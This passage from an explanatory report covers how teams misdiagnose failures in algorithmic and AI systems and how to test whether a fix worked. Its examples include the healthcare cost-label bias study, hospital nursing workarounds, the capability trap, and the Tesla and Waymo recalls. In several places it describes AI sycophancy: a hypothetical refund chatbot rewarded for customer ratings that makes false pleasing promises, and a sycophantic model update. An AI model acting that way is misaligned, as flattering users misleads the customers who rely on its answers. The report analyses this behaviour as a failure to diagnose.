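The fault was that the model predicted cost as a stand-in for need. At the same level of health, black patients' care cost US$1,801 a year less than white patients'. Drawing on earlier research, Obermeyer and colleagues give poverty, transport, distrust and doctors' treatment of black patients as likely reasons. Even a model that predicted cost perfectly would therefore have underestimated how sick black patients were, so more accurate cost predictions would not have removed the bias.

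To test this diagnosis, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients that each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
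| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the black share of the group. The model became better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, which is a loss for a hospital that mainly wants to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the programmes work mostly by preventing emergencies, so using avoidable cost as the label might be a reasonable compromise.

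The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the model, the data and the inputs but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

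This is much stronger evidence than Amsterdam had for its fix, because the researchers identified a mechanism, changed only that, and saw the bias shrink in a second, larger set of data. The 84% figure somewhat overstates the new label's benefit, because the test counted illnesses and the new label was partly a prediction of illness. The test also used past records, so it could not show whether patients became healthier.

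### What human review corrected

Doctors at the hospital had the final say on most enrolments and could see information about each patient beyond the score, but their choices made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. It would have been 26.9% if the doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score.

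A reviewer needs a reason to doubt a misleading score, and a single patient's record would have given a doctor little sign of a pattern across thousands of patients. Reviewers can also come to rely on software, as the operator did in the Uber crash. Amsterdam tried to prevent this with training and written instructions. It also had one employee check each flag, a second investigate and a third decide on the benefit. These steps made it less likely that someone would lose a benefit because of the software. They did less to protect people from the harm of being investigated, which the city was trying to spread fairly, because the second employee cleared many people only after investigating them.

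### What happened after the diagnosis

When Obermeyer and colleagues published their study, they were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a better label for a future version of the product. Regulators acted quickly. GovTech reports that on October 25, 2019, New York's financial and health authorities wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose product Impact Pro was used in the study. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, UnitedHealth said it appreciated the researchers' confirmation that the model was highly predictive of cost, which was true but which nobody had disputed.

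At least part of the industry kept using the method after the discovery. A year later, an investigation by the health news site STAT, summarised in Slashdot's *From a small town in North Carolina to big city hospitals*, found similar problems in several algorithms used by hospitals across the United States. This is not surprising, since Obermeyer and colleagues had described cost prediction as the standard approach, also used by non-profit hospitals and government agencies, each of which would have had to change its own label.

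Newer tools may make it easier to choose a less biased label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) describes a measure called AEquity, which compares possible labels using a small sample. AEquity needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to identify the least biased of total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. A hospital could run such a check before training a model, if it had recorded illness as well as spending.

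## Why teams choose the wrong fix

A year after researchers explained why predicted cost is a poor guide to who is sick, hospitals were still using algorithms with similar problems. A team can go wrong in finding a cause or in acting on it. Most research on why teams make these mistakes comes from outside AI, and some of the best comes from observing nurses at work.

### Nurses who worked around problems

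*Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) reports on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, eight of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. The researchers recorded 194 failures, of which 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medication, and 166 were problems, such as missing supplies or broken equipment.

For 93% of the problems, the nurse did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient. Only 7% of responses addressed the cause, even though the researchers counted any attempt to draw attention to it. One nurse who ran out of clean linen on a night shift took several sets from another unit, which may have left that unit short. In a rarer case, a nurse returned a specialised bed that a new colleague had left on the wrong ward, then phoned the colleague's manager so that it would not happen again.

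Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift coping with such failures. Nine of the ten nurses followed for a whole shift stayed on afterwards, unpaid, for an average of 45 minutes, so they were not lazy. The problems were not technically difficult either. Tucker and Edmondson blame a lack of spare time, managers who were seldom present, and a professional norm of solving problems alone. Seven of nine nurses said they felt gratified when they worked around an obstacle. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that the hospitals had no organisational mechanism for learning from individual failures.

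The study measured whether nurses raised a cause, not whether anyone removed it. The nurses usually knew what was missing, so the study is evidence about neglected causes, not misdiagnosis. A developer who adds a line to a system prompt to stop one complaint, then moves on to the next, is in much the same position as the nurse with the linen.

### Two ways of learning from a failure

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön's 1978 book distinguishes two ways organisations respond to errors, according to Psych Safety's *Organizational Learning*. Single-loop learning corrects errors within an existing framework, and double-loop learning questions the framework. Belshaw's *TB871* illustrates the difference with a thermostat. Turning the heating on when a room falls below 20°C is single-loop learning, and asking whether 20°C is the right temperature is double-loop learning.

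Adjusting the refund chatbot's training until customer ratings recover would be single-loop learning, whereas asking whether the shop should reward the chatbot for high ratings at all would be double-loop learning. That question is harder to raise because whoever chose to reward high ratings may have to defend the choice. Argyris and Schön thought such defensiveness was the main barrier to learning.

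A quick fix can also make a later repair less likely. Systems researchers call this pattern "shifting the burden". The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* illustrates it with an insurance company whose branch office receives a claim too complicated for its staff. Head office sends experts, which works, and the branch asks for them again. Ambitious staff leave because the interesting work happens elsewhere, and the branch becomes less and less able to handle difficult claims. An AI company could do the same by having a separate safety team write a filter for every bad answer. The filters would reduce complaints, and the people who train the model would have less reason to learn why it gives those answers.

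### Settling on the first plausible cause

Developers may stop looking for other explanations once they have a believable one. In *A Tale from the Trenches* (Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues, 2020), researchers watched ten developers at one software company for up to an hour each and classified 2,084 actions. They judged that a cognitive bias had affected 953 of the actions. The developers later undid, redid or discarded 80% of those, compared with 31% of the rest. The most common bias was fixation, or sticking to an initial assumption despite evidence against it. One developer was sure that a query was badly written and tried five versions of it before noticing that the programming environment had stopped working.

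These figures probably overstate the harm. The researchers worked from records of whole sessions, so knowing that a developer later abandoned an action could have made it look more biased. They also note that biases can save time, which they could not measure.

*A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (Li and Coblenz, 2026) followed 12 professional developers through 17 debugging tasks in their own code. None stated a formal hypothesis. They worked from loose suspicions, and in nine tasks they tested a first fix and then had to go back to diagnosing the bug. A wrong first idea did limited damage because the developers could quickly see that the bug was still there. Feedback is much slower when a chatbot fails in one conversation out of 50.

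One remedy is to write down several possible causes before changing anything. In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (2020), developers who received a list of potential causes were six times more likely to succeed. But a real team has to write its own list, which may omit the true cause. A team may have settled on a cause too early if its notes contain only one explanation, or if each failed fix leads to a slightly stronger version of the same fix.

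### Changing only what the team controls

A team can usually change its own part of a product without asking anyone, but fixing another team's part takes meetings, and the other team may disagree. In the nursing study, 91% of the problems involved a breakdown in passing information or materials to the nurse, so the cause often lay in another department. Yet for 42% of problems, nurses turned to someone they were close to instead of the person best placed to correct the fault.

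*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) reports interviews with five practitioners building products on language models, including banking chatbots and tools for summarising calls. Most preferred to fix failures by editing the prompt. One said, "if we could fix it with prompting, we did". Another described three developers trying about 100 queries in sessions of an hour or two, then settling on the system prompt if the answers looked good. One team could do a proper human review only about once a month.

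The practitioners had good reasons to edit prompts: prompts are quick and easy to change, and one team had found that a separate filter would slow down its product. Lee and Kahng did not check whether the edits addressed the right causes, and five people are too few to represent the industry. But the interviews show how the speed of a fix can determine which one a team tries first.

The opposite mistake is to change the model when the fault lies in the software or setup around it. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analysed 705 failures that users of open-source language models reported. The main difficulties came from the software environment, configuration and deployment, not from flaws in the models. Retraining would probably not have fixed most of these failures. Many of those users run models on their own equipment, so the pattern may not hold for a commercial chatbot.

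A team can check for this bias by asking what it would change if it controlled the whole product. If the answer differs from the fix it has chosen, the way the organisation divides responsibility among teams may have influenced the diagnosis.

### Protecting a metric

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. At one car company, team leaders had to meet a daily "pack count". When a machine began producing many faulty parts, they ran it faster to meet the count instead of stopping to repair it.

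This can be rational for the team leader but bad for the factory. In an invented example, a line makes 100 packs an hour, 20 of them faulty, and a repair would take two hours.

| Choice in the first eight-hour shift | Good packs, first shift | Good packs, second shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 640 | 640 | 1,280 |
| Stop for two hours and repair | 600 | 800 | 1,400 |

The repair gains the factory 120 packs over two shifts. But the leader who orders it ends the shift 40 packs down, and the next leader gets the benefit. Facebook made a similar choice on a larger scale when it refused to launch ranking repairs that would materially reduce its engagement metric.

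If a team has rejected several fixes because they would lower one metric, and nobody estimated what users would gain, that metric probably determines which fix the team chooses.

### Blaming users or operators

People tend to look for causes close to a failure in time and place. They may blame the person who pressed the button and overlook the training course or design decision that led to the mistake, perhaps years earlier. Psychologists use the term "fundamental attribution error" for the habit of blaming a person's character over their situation.

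Acting on the wrong explanation can seem to confirm it. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, managers who believe that staff are slacking press them for six more hours of productive work per person each week. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and web browsing, and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. The managers don't see that this work is being skipped. They see productive work rise by the full six hours and conclude that all six had been slack, three times the real amount. Months later the neglected work causes new failures, and the managers blame the staff again.

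At one company in the case studies, a costly new product development process had little effect. Managers blamed engineers' lack of discipline, while the engineers said they had never had time to learn the new tools alongside their normal work. Each group had reason to favor its own account, and some staff are careless, so a better test is whether different people make the same mistake. After the hospital in the earlier example retrained its staff, another surgeon implanted a wrong lens, which suggests that the problem lay more in the operating room conditions than in either surgeon.

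### Legal and reputational defence

A written diagnosis can help engineers prevent the next failure, but it can also help someone sue the company. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is based on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators about how companies respond to cyberattacks. Lawyers often run the investigations that follow an attack because US law can keep their communications with outside experts confidential. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

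To protect that confidentiality, lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and they limit which of the client's staff can see the findings. They increasingly ask for no final report. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), lawyers became more restrictive after a court ordered the bank Capital One to share its investigators' report on a theft of 100 million customers' data.

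The interviews are good evidence of what lawyers do, but not of how many later breaches resulted. The legal risk is also real, and without it a company might have less reason to prevent attacks. Schwarcz and colleagues therefore propose protecting the investigation's documents whether or not a lawyer is involved, and requiring companies to disclose specific evidence about the attack.

Concern for reputation can have a similar effect. Popchanovska and colleagues draw on research into crisis communication, which divides companies' responses into denying responsibility, playing it down, and making amends. They argue that denial leaves the hazard in place and delays the information that courts and regulators need to act. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not measure the delay.

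AI companies are vulnerable to the same pressures, although OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of some of their failures. An employee can notice the problem when an investigation ends without a written cause, or when the engineers who must fix the failure are not allowed to read the findings.

### Rewarding rescue over prevention

An engineer who works all night to restore a service is easier to notice than a colleague who prevented a failure six months earlier. Repenning and Sterman took the title of their paper, "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened", from a remark by an engineer at a car company. In another interview, a project leader said that the company rewarded heroes, and that this was how they had got their own job.

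Managers who were promoted for rescuing projects may favour people like themselves, so the preference can last. This preference also gives staff a reason to hide faults until they have a solution. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each of them overstated progress and hoped that somebody else's fault would be discovered first. These are individual accounts, and the case studies do not compare promotion rates.

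A team can check whether it credits prevention by asking managers who rescued the last troubled launch and who prevented a failure in the one before. If they can answer only the first question, prevention probably earns little credit.

### The capability trap

A team that lacks time can choose the wrong fix even when everyone knows the causes and wants to repair them. Skipping improvement work frees up hours immediately, but the damage appears later. As performance falls, the team has to spend more time on urgent work, which leaves less for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this decline the capability trap.

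Suppose a team has 40 hours a week. Each open fault costs two hours of patching a week, a repair takes ten hours, and one new fault arrives every week. With *N* open faults, patching takes 2*N* hours and leaves time for (40 − 2*N*) ÷ 10 repairs. The number of open faults therefore changes each week by

1 − (40 − 2*N*) ÷ 10 = 0.2*N* − 3

This is zero when *N* is 15. Below 15 the team repairs faults faster than they arrive, and above 15 it falls further behind. In the table, fractions stand for partly finished repairs.

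| Open faults at the start | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12.9 | 10.7 | 6.1 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 16 | 17.1 | 19.3 | 23.2 |

A short emergency can leave a healthy team with more faults than its usual routine can handle. Suppose the team has 12 open faults, and its managers ask it to spend all its repair time for four weeks, a total of 52 hours, on a product launch. The patches hold, so users notice nothing, but the number of faults rises to 16. The team then returns to its old routine, but about nine weeks later, patching takes up the whole week.

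The team needs less outside help to recover if the help comes early. With 16 open faults, 20 hours of help would cover two repairs and bring the number down to 14, after which the team could recover by itself. With 20 open faults, it would need 60 hours. With 16 faults, the team could also manage without outside help by leaving five of them unpatched for two weeks and spending the time on repairs. That would bring the number down to about 14, but users would see more failures in the meantime, and a manager might conclude that the plan was not working.

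Misdiagnosis makes the trap easier to fall into. If half the team's repairs miss the cause, each successful repair takes 20 hours on average, and the tipping point drops from 15 open faults to 10.

Real faults differ in cost, and real teams can drop a feature or leave a minor fault unfixed, so the threshold is unlikely to be as sharp in practice. Repenning and Sterman report seeing the pattern in almost every organisation they studied, but they inferred it from interviews, records and simulations and did not measure a tipping point. *The Capability Trap* extends the idea to a fatal bridge collapse in Minneapolis and to US health care.

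### When a patch is the right choice

A team should not always repair the cause. With the figures above, a ten-hour repair takes as long as five weeks of patching. If the team has only an even chance of picking the right cause each time, the repair will take 20 hours on average, as long as ten weeks of patching. In that case, a team that plans to replace the product in six weeks would do better to spend 12 hours patching it. Even Repenning and Sterman, who object to making a habit of quick fixes, accept that a manager whose production line has stopped should get it running before thinking about training.

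Developers can also fix a bug with only a partial understanding of it. Those whom Li and Coblenz observed tried to learn as little about the code as they could while still fixing the bug, because understanding a large system takes so long. One of them, working on an operating system with more than a million lines of code, searched the history of changes instead of studying the faulty part. The bug was already fixed in the latest version, so a thorough diagnosis would have been wasted effort.

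Some fixes also look foolish only in hindsight. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event, once it has happened, as more predictable than it was. Suppose a team made 30 changes in the month before a failure, and testers had expressed a vague worry about six of them. An investigator who knows which change caused the failure will see that testers had worried about it, and may conclude that the team ignored a clear warning. But the team had six such warnings at the time, and at least five of them were false alarms. The unease that OpenAI's testers felt before the sycophantic update was a warning of this kind.

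To reduce hindsight bias, an investigator can show the evidence the team had on the day of its decision to an engineer who doesn't know the true cause, and ask them to rank the likely causes. If that engineer also ranks the true cause near the bottom, the team probably made a reasonable mistake.

### Misdiagnosis or overruled diagnosis

A company that chose the wrong fix may have misunderstood the failure, or it may have understood it and decided to do something else. Better logs and debugging tools would help only with a misunderstanding. Documents written before the outcome was known are the best evidence of which happened, because many people will later remember having been right even if they were wrong.

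| What the earlier documents show | What went wrong | What might prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had suggested the true cause | Misdiagnosis | More hypotheses and better tests |
| An engineer had suggested it, but the people deciding never heard | The diagnosis got lost | A direct way to report causes |
| The people deciding heard it but believed another explanation | Misdiagnosis by the people in charge | A quick experiment to compare the two |
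| The people deciding accepted it but chose another fix because of cost, a deadline or a metric | They overruled the diagnosis | A change of goal, or a date to reconsider |

Anthropic's removal of its workaround in August 2025 belongs in the first row because its engineers believed they had solved the root cause. Facebook's rejected ranking repairs belong in the last row. No tester had explicitly named sycophancy before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so that decision did not overrule a diagnosis. An investigator would have to establish who read the lawyers' early advice against averaging, and how they interpreted it, before placing Robodebt in the table.

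The people in charge sometimes have good reason to overrule a diagnosis. They may know about costs that the engineers don't, and a company can reasonably accept a small, well-understood fault. The choice is easier to defend if they write down at the time which cause they accept, why they are leaving it in place, and who will bear the harm. The record also shows later readers that the company knew about the fault, which may be why some companies would prefer not to write one.

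## Testing whether the fix worked

Complaints may stop after a fix even if the team misdiagnosed the problem, perhaps because it was a quiet week or because customers gave up complaining. To find out whether the fix worked, the team needs a test that would fail if the problem were still there.

### A procedure

1. Write down what the suspected cause predicts.
2. Reproduce the failure in the unfixed product and record how often it happens.
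3. Apply the fix alone and repeat the test.
4. Withdraw the fix in a safe setting and see whether the failure returns.
5. Test similar cases that nobody has reported.
6. Check for the opposite failure.
7. Release the fix in stages.
8. Set a date for a review and a condition for rolling the fix back.

A team has to write down what it expects a fix to do before it sees the result. Suppose the refund chatbot's developers blame only the old transcripts. They should then predict that new transcripts will cut false promises from 80 per 1,000 refund chats to almost none. In the invented figures used earlier, the number falls only to 55. The team can tell from its written prediction that it has missed something, when it might otherwise have reported a 31% improvement and moved on.

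A prediction is most useful when rival explanations don't share it. Old transcripts would teach the chatbot to promise refunds within 90 days in particular, while a reward for high ratings would also encourage other pleasing promises, such as free delivery. Counting those other promises helps to tell the two causes apart.

In an emergency, a team may have to make several changes at once. It can still test them separately afterwards on a private copy. Otherwise it may keep a useless change for years because nobody dares to remove it.

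Removing a fix and then restoring it helps a team check that the failure didn't stop by coincidence. If the failure returns without the fix and stops again with it, any other cause would have had to change at the same times. The team can run this test by replaying recorded conversations on a test server, so that no customer receives a false promise. Makers of driverless cars can use simulations or a closed track.

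To test the similar cases, the team might ask the chatbot about repairs and delivery, or ask the refund question in another language. To check for the opposite failure, the team needs test cases in which customers with broken tables are owed cash. These checks should continue after release, since Amsterdam's reweighted Smart Check looked fairer on old applications but showed new biases in its pilot.

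### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a different chatbot invents a refund once in 2,000 conversations. The team changes something, runs 1,000 test conversations and finds no invented refunds. If the change did nothing, the chance of this result is

(1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

A clean run of 1,000 is therefore the likeliest result even for a useless fix. To bring the chance down to 5%, the usual standard for 95% confidence, the team needs *n* tests, where

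*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 1/2,000) ≈ 6,000

A good approximation for any rare failure is three divided by its rate.

| Tests without a failure | Chance if the fix does nothing | Chance if the fix halves the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 78% |
| 2,000 | 37% | 61% |
| 6,000 | 5% | 22% |
| 12,000 | 0.2% | 5% |

Even 6,000 clean tests don't show that the failure is gone, because a fix that only halved the failure rate would pass them all 22% of the time. The chance that a fix worked also depends on how likely it was to work before testing, so 95% confidence doesn't mean a 95% chance that it worked. If half of such fixes work completely and the rest do nothing, 1,000 clean tests raise the chance that this one worked from 50% to 62%, and 6,000 raise it to 95%.

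Reproducing the failure first can save most of this effort. If the team finds a kind of question that triggers an invented refund one time in five, 14 tests of that kind of question without a failure are enough. But those tests cover only one way the failure can happen, so the team still needs to test some ordinary conversations. The calculation also assumes that a tester can recognise each failure. If the problem is a slight fall in average quality, the team has to compare success rates instead.

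The same arithmetic limits what a staged release can show. If a shop has 20,000 conversations a week and applies the fix to 5% of them, it can observe the fix in 1,000 conversations a week. A new fault that affects one conversation in 50 would probably appear within a day. It would take about six weeks to show that the old one-in-2,000 fault has become rarer, so the team should keep counting occurrences of that fault as it widens the release. For a recommender system, small stages also can't show how publishers will adapt.

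### Why complaints fall after a useless fix

Suppose weekly complaints vary by chance around an average of 20, and the team acts only after a week with 30. The expected number for the next week is 20 even if the fix does nothing, so the team will usually see a large fall and credit the fix. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high count to be followed by a more ordinary one.

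Suppose customers complain independently of each other, and 30 or more complaints arrive in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If a company ships a useless fix after such a week, the next week will still have fewer than 30 complaints about 98% of the time, so the fix will nearly always appear to help. A company that tracks 50 such kinds of complaint would see about one peak like this every week.

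A real fault could also produce 30 complaints, but the number would then stay high until somebody fixed the fault. An A/B test of the fix is the most reliable way to tell, because a chance peak subsides in both groups. If the team can't run one, it should compare several later weeks with the long-run average instead of with the peak. Four ordinary weeks would bring about 80 complaints, usually between 62 and 98. A fix that halved complaints would reduce the total to about 40.

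### How US regulators check a remedy

Cars are among the few AI products with an outside body that checks whether a fix worked. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and describe a remedy. A software "recall" is usually an update that the company sends to the car. If the failures continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether the remedy was adequate. It can also demand internal records. In a letter to the driverless taxi company Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA warned of penalties of up to about $139 million for failing to answer.

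### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), investigators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles, accepting that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

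The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

- An option to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever. With this setting, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also cancels the cruise control, and the car slows down noticeably.
- Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs away from highways.
- Closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts.
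- A one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings.
- Larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in two models.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query after identifying 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. In nine, the car hit something in its path. Six involved a loss of control on a slippery road, and in five the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on.

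These crashes show that the remedy did not end the problem, but they do not show whether the remedy reduced it. To find that out, NHTSA needed to know how far people drove with Autopilot on, with and without the remedy, so it asked Tesla for weekly mileage. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the changes would prevent. Making such a prediction is the first step of the procedure above.

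NHTSA also tested part of the remedy directly. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, it could find no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software. These tests are better evidence about the warnings than the crash count, though they apply only to drivers whose camera is blocked.

The one-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could switch it on or off, even while driving. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, said in Fortune (2024) that NHTSA was questioning how Tesla could call something a remedy when it stayed switched off. NHTSA asked how many cars had the option on each week. Comparing those cars with the rest would help test the fix, but drivers who choose a safety feature may be more careful anyway.

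Tesla adjusted the closer monitoring after releasing it, and around the same time sent out separate updates to reduce skids on wet roads and collisions in turning lanes. NHTSA wanted to know why these updates had not been part of the recall. They may well have made the cars safer, but they make the recall harder to evaluate, because either the recall or the updates could have caused a later fall in skids.

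More than two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 vehicles (98.8%) as remedied, which means only that they received the update. If NHTSA finds the remedy inadequate, it could seek further changes or make Tesla limit where Autopilot works, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*.

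A closed investigation does not necessarily mean that a fix worked. In July 2026 NHTSA closed an inquiry into unexpected braking by Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports. It also closed an inquiry into Smart Summon, which lets a parked car drive to its owner, after Tesla had released six updates. Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

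### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped and then drove on too early. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive it past.

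Neither part caused the failure alone, so testing only the new predictions could have missed it. If the diagnosis is right, these violations should stop once cars no longer put the bus's progress ahead of staying still. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo installed an update that made this change, and it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

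The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars by the time it wrote to NHTSA. According to The Robot Report, five came after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) dates those five to November. Some may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the update, so these five alone are weak evidence that it failed. But Education Week (2026) reports that violations continued after the December recall. By then Austin had counted 23, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

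On the day the Board did so, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened a separate investigation. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, so this crash should not count as another failure to stop for a bus.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school-bus incidents it identified came after Waymo completed its software fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also notes that the total number of incidents is hidden.

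A majority of incidents after the fix doesn't show that it failed, because the period after it was also much longer. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the roughly nine school weeks before the update and 60 after it. The table shows how much the comparison depends on the dates.

| Period | Incidents | School weeks | Incidents per school week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 40 | 9 | 4.4 |
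| After it, if they continued until November 2026 | 60 | 36 | 1.7 |
| After it, if they stopped in mid-March | 60 | 14 | 4.3 |

If the incidents continued all year, the update may have cut the rate by more than half. If they stopped in March, the update may have done almost nothing, and a later change may have solved the problem. Waymo's lack of citations fits the second possibility, but police don't issue a citation for every violation.

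Even these rates don't account for how often the cars met a school bus, which would have risen if Waymo was running more taxis. In December 2025, NHTSA had asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, and had requested the date, software version and reason for every relevant change. With that information, investigators could calculate violations per encounter for each software version.

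The update is also hard to judge because Waymo released it together with other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses. That was sensible for safety, but any change in violations on the road reflects all the improvements combined. Waymo reported successful validation before the release, but if its tests covered only cars that stopped and then moved off too soon, they could have missed other kinds of failure. In the incident that prompted NHTSA's first investigation, the car came from a side street and turned around the front of the bus.

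### Waymo on freeways

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes shows more clearly what can happen when a company lifts a mitigation before finding the cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to June, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers those of October and November.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
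|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had added "operational mitigations" |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from June 16 and resumed from June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Released an update on November 6 |
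| November 9 | Three more incidents | |
| November 10 | A car used the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic | Stopped freeway trips nationwide, after California had banned them there |

After the April restriction, Waymo improved its cars' awareness of freeway closures and their response to them through operational measures. Better information about planned closures could have prevented the Phoenix incidents, but it would not necessarily help a car that failed to recognise a row of cones or gave more weight to avoiding another hazard. Waymo named both faults after the May incidents, without saying how many cars each had affected. It did not make the return to freeways depend on finding the root causes until then.

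The June update was meant to fix those causes as well as mitigate their effects. It improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave the zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for its remote staff to help a car that had entered one. By early November there had been 11 more incidents, which may have had the same causes or new ones. Without figures for freeway miles or closures, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the update made incidents rarer.

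AiSeek's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban* (2026) dates the update to November 6. The three incidents three days later don't prove that it failed, because the cars involved may not have had the new software yet. Waymo had needed 12 days to send its school-bus update to every car.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after days with five and seven incidents, so the following weeks would probably have been quieter whatever it did, because of regression to the mean. The incidents may also have been related. If several cars met the same badly marked closure, seven incidents would be closer to one failure than to seven independent ones.

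In November Waymo filed two recalls covering 4,488 vehicles. It had already updated the software for the recall about police hand signals. It had no final remedy for the one about closed lanes, and kept its cars off freeways instead. Similarly, in an earlier recall over flooded roads, NHTSA listed tighter weather limits and new maps as an "interim remedy" while Waymo worked on a permanent one. Such limits can prevent harm immediately, but a month without freeway incidents is not evidence that the software works if the cars stayed off freeways that month.

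### Crash rates and specific faults

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. This is consistent with the recalls because Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed-lane incidents, so neither would have worsened its crash record. For the same reason, a good crash record cannot show that Waymo has fixed either fault.

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
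|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes compared with human drivers | How dangerous the service is overall | Whether a fault that has not yet caused a crash remains |
| Violations after an update | That the failure still happens | Whether it has become rarer |
| Citations | How often police acted on a violation | How many violations they missed |
| Share of cars updated | Whether the fix reached the cars | Whether the fix works |
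| Violations per stopped bus or closed lane | Whether the failure has become rarer | How much harm the next one could do |

Axios reports that Waymo also said its November 2025 update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That could be true even if the update didn't fully fix the fault, because people illegally pass school buses too. A comparison with human drivers helps regulators and the company decide whether the cars should be on the road, but to judge the update, Waymo would have to compare the cars' behaviour before and after it.

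A company can also suspend only part of a service. If Waymo's crash figures are right, taking its cars off every road could lead to more injuries, because passengers would go back to human drivers. Austin's school district asked Waymo only to stay away from schools at the start and end of the school day until it could show that its cars would obey the law. That would have kept the cars away from many of the stopped buses while Waymo tested its fix, and left the rest of the service running.
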